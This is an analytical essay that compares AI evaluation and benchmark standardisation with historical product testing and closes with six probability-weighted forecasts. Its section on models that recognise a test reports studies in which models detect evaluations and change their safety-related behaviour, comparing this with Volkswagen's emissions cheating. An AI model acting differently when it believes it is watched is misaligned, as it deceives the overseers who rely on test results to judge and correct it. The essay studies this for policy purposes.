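Evaluators own little equipment that is tied to one AI test. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad collection of tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. That is expensive for a university but cheap compared with a $20 million crash-dummy programme, and the same chips can run a different test the next day. Revisions can also be quick, whereas engineers have spent decades on a single dummy. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how the organisers removed errors reported by the public and questions that were easy to answer by searching the web, then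 settled on a final set of 2,500 questions by April 2025, though they evidently missed some errors.

Some AI evaluations will remain slow and expensive. For example, a trial of whether a model helps people carry out a dangerous task needs participants, a control group and careful supervision. Laboratories that become good at running such trials may be reluctant to change them.

AI evaluators also want to compare new results with old ones, but they can do so more easily than product testers. A crash laboratory must destroy cars to compare two dummies, whereas an evaluator can run last year's models on this year's test if their developers still make them available. Yu and colleagues advise evaluators to record the exact version of the model, the prompts and any AI judge so that others can repeat the test, and to keep refining benchmarks with help from the people whom AI affects. These recommendations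 conflict because scores from a refined benchmark can't be directly compared with earlier ones. Evaluators could run the old and new editions side by side for a year.

Legal reliance should lock in AI evaluations in almost the same way as it did product tests. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarks. They point out that, under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks are expected to inform the requirements for accuracy and robustness and to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Once a law cites a test, it hardly matters that software is cheap, because a committee needs about as long to redraft, consult on and approve a list of questions as it does a furnace test.

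An evaluation can also gain authority without passing through a committee. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and officials talk about evaluations as if they were agreed standards, although the firms that sell AI systems design many of them. Tobacco companies helped write the ISO smoking tests, so a formal process doesn't keep industry out, but it does at least give outsiders a draft to object to.

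Some AI safety benchmarks face the rabbit problem too. Many use a second AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a better judge may look worse wherever it disagrees with the existing one. When questions have a right answer, experts can check the disputed cases to see which judge is correct, as they did in physics. This is harder to do for harm. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that demographic groups systematically disagree about how harmful the same scenario is, so there may be no single right answer for the judge to match.

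Designing to the test is probably a bigger problem for AI than for cars. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data accidentally included several standard benchmarks. A model's score on questions it has already seen may be a poor guide to how it handles new ones. Running a test doesn't change a model unless its developer trains on the results, so Issues in Science and Technology overgeneralises when it describes benchmarks as direct inputs to what a model learns to maximise. But developers compete on public rankings, which gives them good reason to train for whatever the rankings measure.

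A safety score can also rise without any work on safety. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that results on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general ability. A company could therefore advertise a more capable model as safer.

### Models that recognise a test

A car cannot detect that it is in a crash test, but in 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. A language model might also behave differently during a test, even if nobody designed it to.

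Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. The real sessions came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's own traffic.

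Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which making models more or less aware of a test changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction varied. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested.

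These results can both be right, since a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, or change its behaviour without mentioning the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, supports treating these as separate questions. The direction of the error is also uncertain. A model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real.

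This uncertainty has already undermined at least one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not trust the results. The FTC made a similar choice when it withdrew its cigarette test because the results were misleading.

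Writing a test into regulation is riskier for AI models than for products because a model may recognise the test. A regulator normally publishes a test and keeps it the same so that every firm faces identical conditions. Publishing an AI evaluation makes it easier for models to recognise and for developers to train for. A regulator could keep the questions secret and change them often, but a developer that failed might then object, as Chrysler did in 1972, that it could not check its product against the government's test beforehand.

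### Three positions on early standards

Some people want to standardise AI tests now. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) favours a formal standards process and notes that NIST lists shared testing practices among the topics that are urgent and "ready for standardization". Early standardisation would set minimum requirements for careless developers and give small firms methods they could not have designed themselves. The record of seat belts supports this view.

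The best reply is that most of the benefit came from the belt, not the test. A law that requires a score on a set of prompts doesn't add any particular protection to a model, and a developer may be able to reach the score by training on similar prompts. That makes California's foam test the closer parallel, since furniture makers passed it without making furniture much safer. Yu and colleagues propose severity scales but worry that regulators might standardise them too soon.

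Others would wait until measurement improves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with the testing of cars and aircraft. He asked for money for measurement research so that a testing regime would work, which is not the same as opposing one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that evaluations of a model's values can produce very different results after simple changes to the experiment. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a formal theory of measurement that standards could draw on.

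Abdu and Jacobs reply that comparing AI with more mature industries can become a way to delay or defeat regulation while leaving companies to decide when the science is ready. Another objection, from the product cases, is that car regulators learned a lot about measurement by running imperfect tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes a middle course, offering its guidelines as a starting point and suggesting that some become formal requirements as the field matures.

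A third group would codify the developer's duties and leave the tests open. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Three of the main ones are:

- The developer has considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task could not manage the real dangerous task.
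- The testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

Outside experts would review the defence, and development would have to stop if it was inadequate. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues propose standardising the reasoning instead of the test. Evaluators would define what they want to measure, turn the definition into a scoring procedure and then apply it. Under a proposal in *Issues in Science and Technology*, every major evaluation framework would expire unless someone showed that it still works.

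Under this approach, a firm can follow a good procedure and still choose a poor test, as it can under Europe's new quality management standard. The strictness of review also depends on the reviewers. They might accept any well-written argument, or they might reject nearly all arguments because, as Barnett and Thiergart concede, developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. Rejecting nearly all of them could halt development altogether, even though the duty sounds flexible.

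The product cases mainly support the third position and, to a lesser extent, the first. Duties and reviews stay useful longer than fixed questions, but a few minimum tests with expiry dates would make it harder for a developer to pass with paperwork alone.

### Six predictions

The percentages below are rough judgments, and several of the predictions apply only if someone codifies a test.

1. If a law or a cited standard adopts a fixed set of questions with a pass mark, the questions will stop separating the leading models within three years (85 percent). By 2013, every car that IIHS rated was getting the top grade in its moderate overlap test, and AI scores rise much faster than crash ratings did. A clear gap between the best and fifth-best models after three years would refute this.

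2. The EU will not make a single set of questions with a numerical pass mark the only way to gain a presumption of conformity for accuracy or robustness before 2029 (85 percent). English building law similarly asks for stability for "a reasonable period" and leaves the minutes to guidance. One such citation in the Official Journal would prove the prediction wrong.

3. Once most of the largest developers share a test for a dangerous ability, most of them will still be using it two years after researchers document a serious flaw (60 percent). The supporting case is the English fire-resistance tables, which most designers follow by choice. Confidence is modest because AI developers can switch so cheaply. If most of them drop the test within two years, informal lock-in is weaker than the product cases suggest.

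4. When evaluators replace the questions in a well-known safety benchmark with new ones of similar difficulty, the leading models will do worse on average (75 percent). Six of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings fell short of that grade when IIHS hit the passenger's side. Child seats, however, did about as well on a new bench as on the old one. Five such replacements with no average fall in scores would count strongly against the prediction.

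5. Regulators will replace any flawed AI test that they have codified within ten years of a workable alternative appearing (80 percent). The child-seat bench, which took three to six years, is a better guide here than the rabbit eye test, because AI evaluators can correct a faulty yardstick without new animals or equipment. A codified AI test that outlasts a proven rival by more than ten years would refute this.

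6. By the end of 2029, at least one law, standard or official code will require developers to report whether a model appeared to recognise its safety tests (55 percent). The supporting case is Volkswagen, which showed that a regulator can't rely on a test that the product can detect. It is a single case of deliberate cheating, so it gives only weak support. The prediction fails if no such requirement exists by that date.
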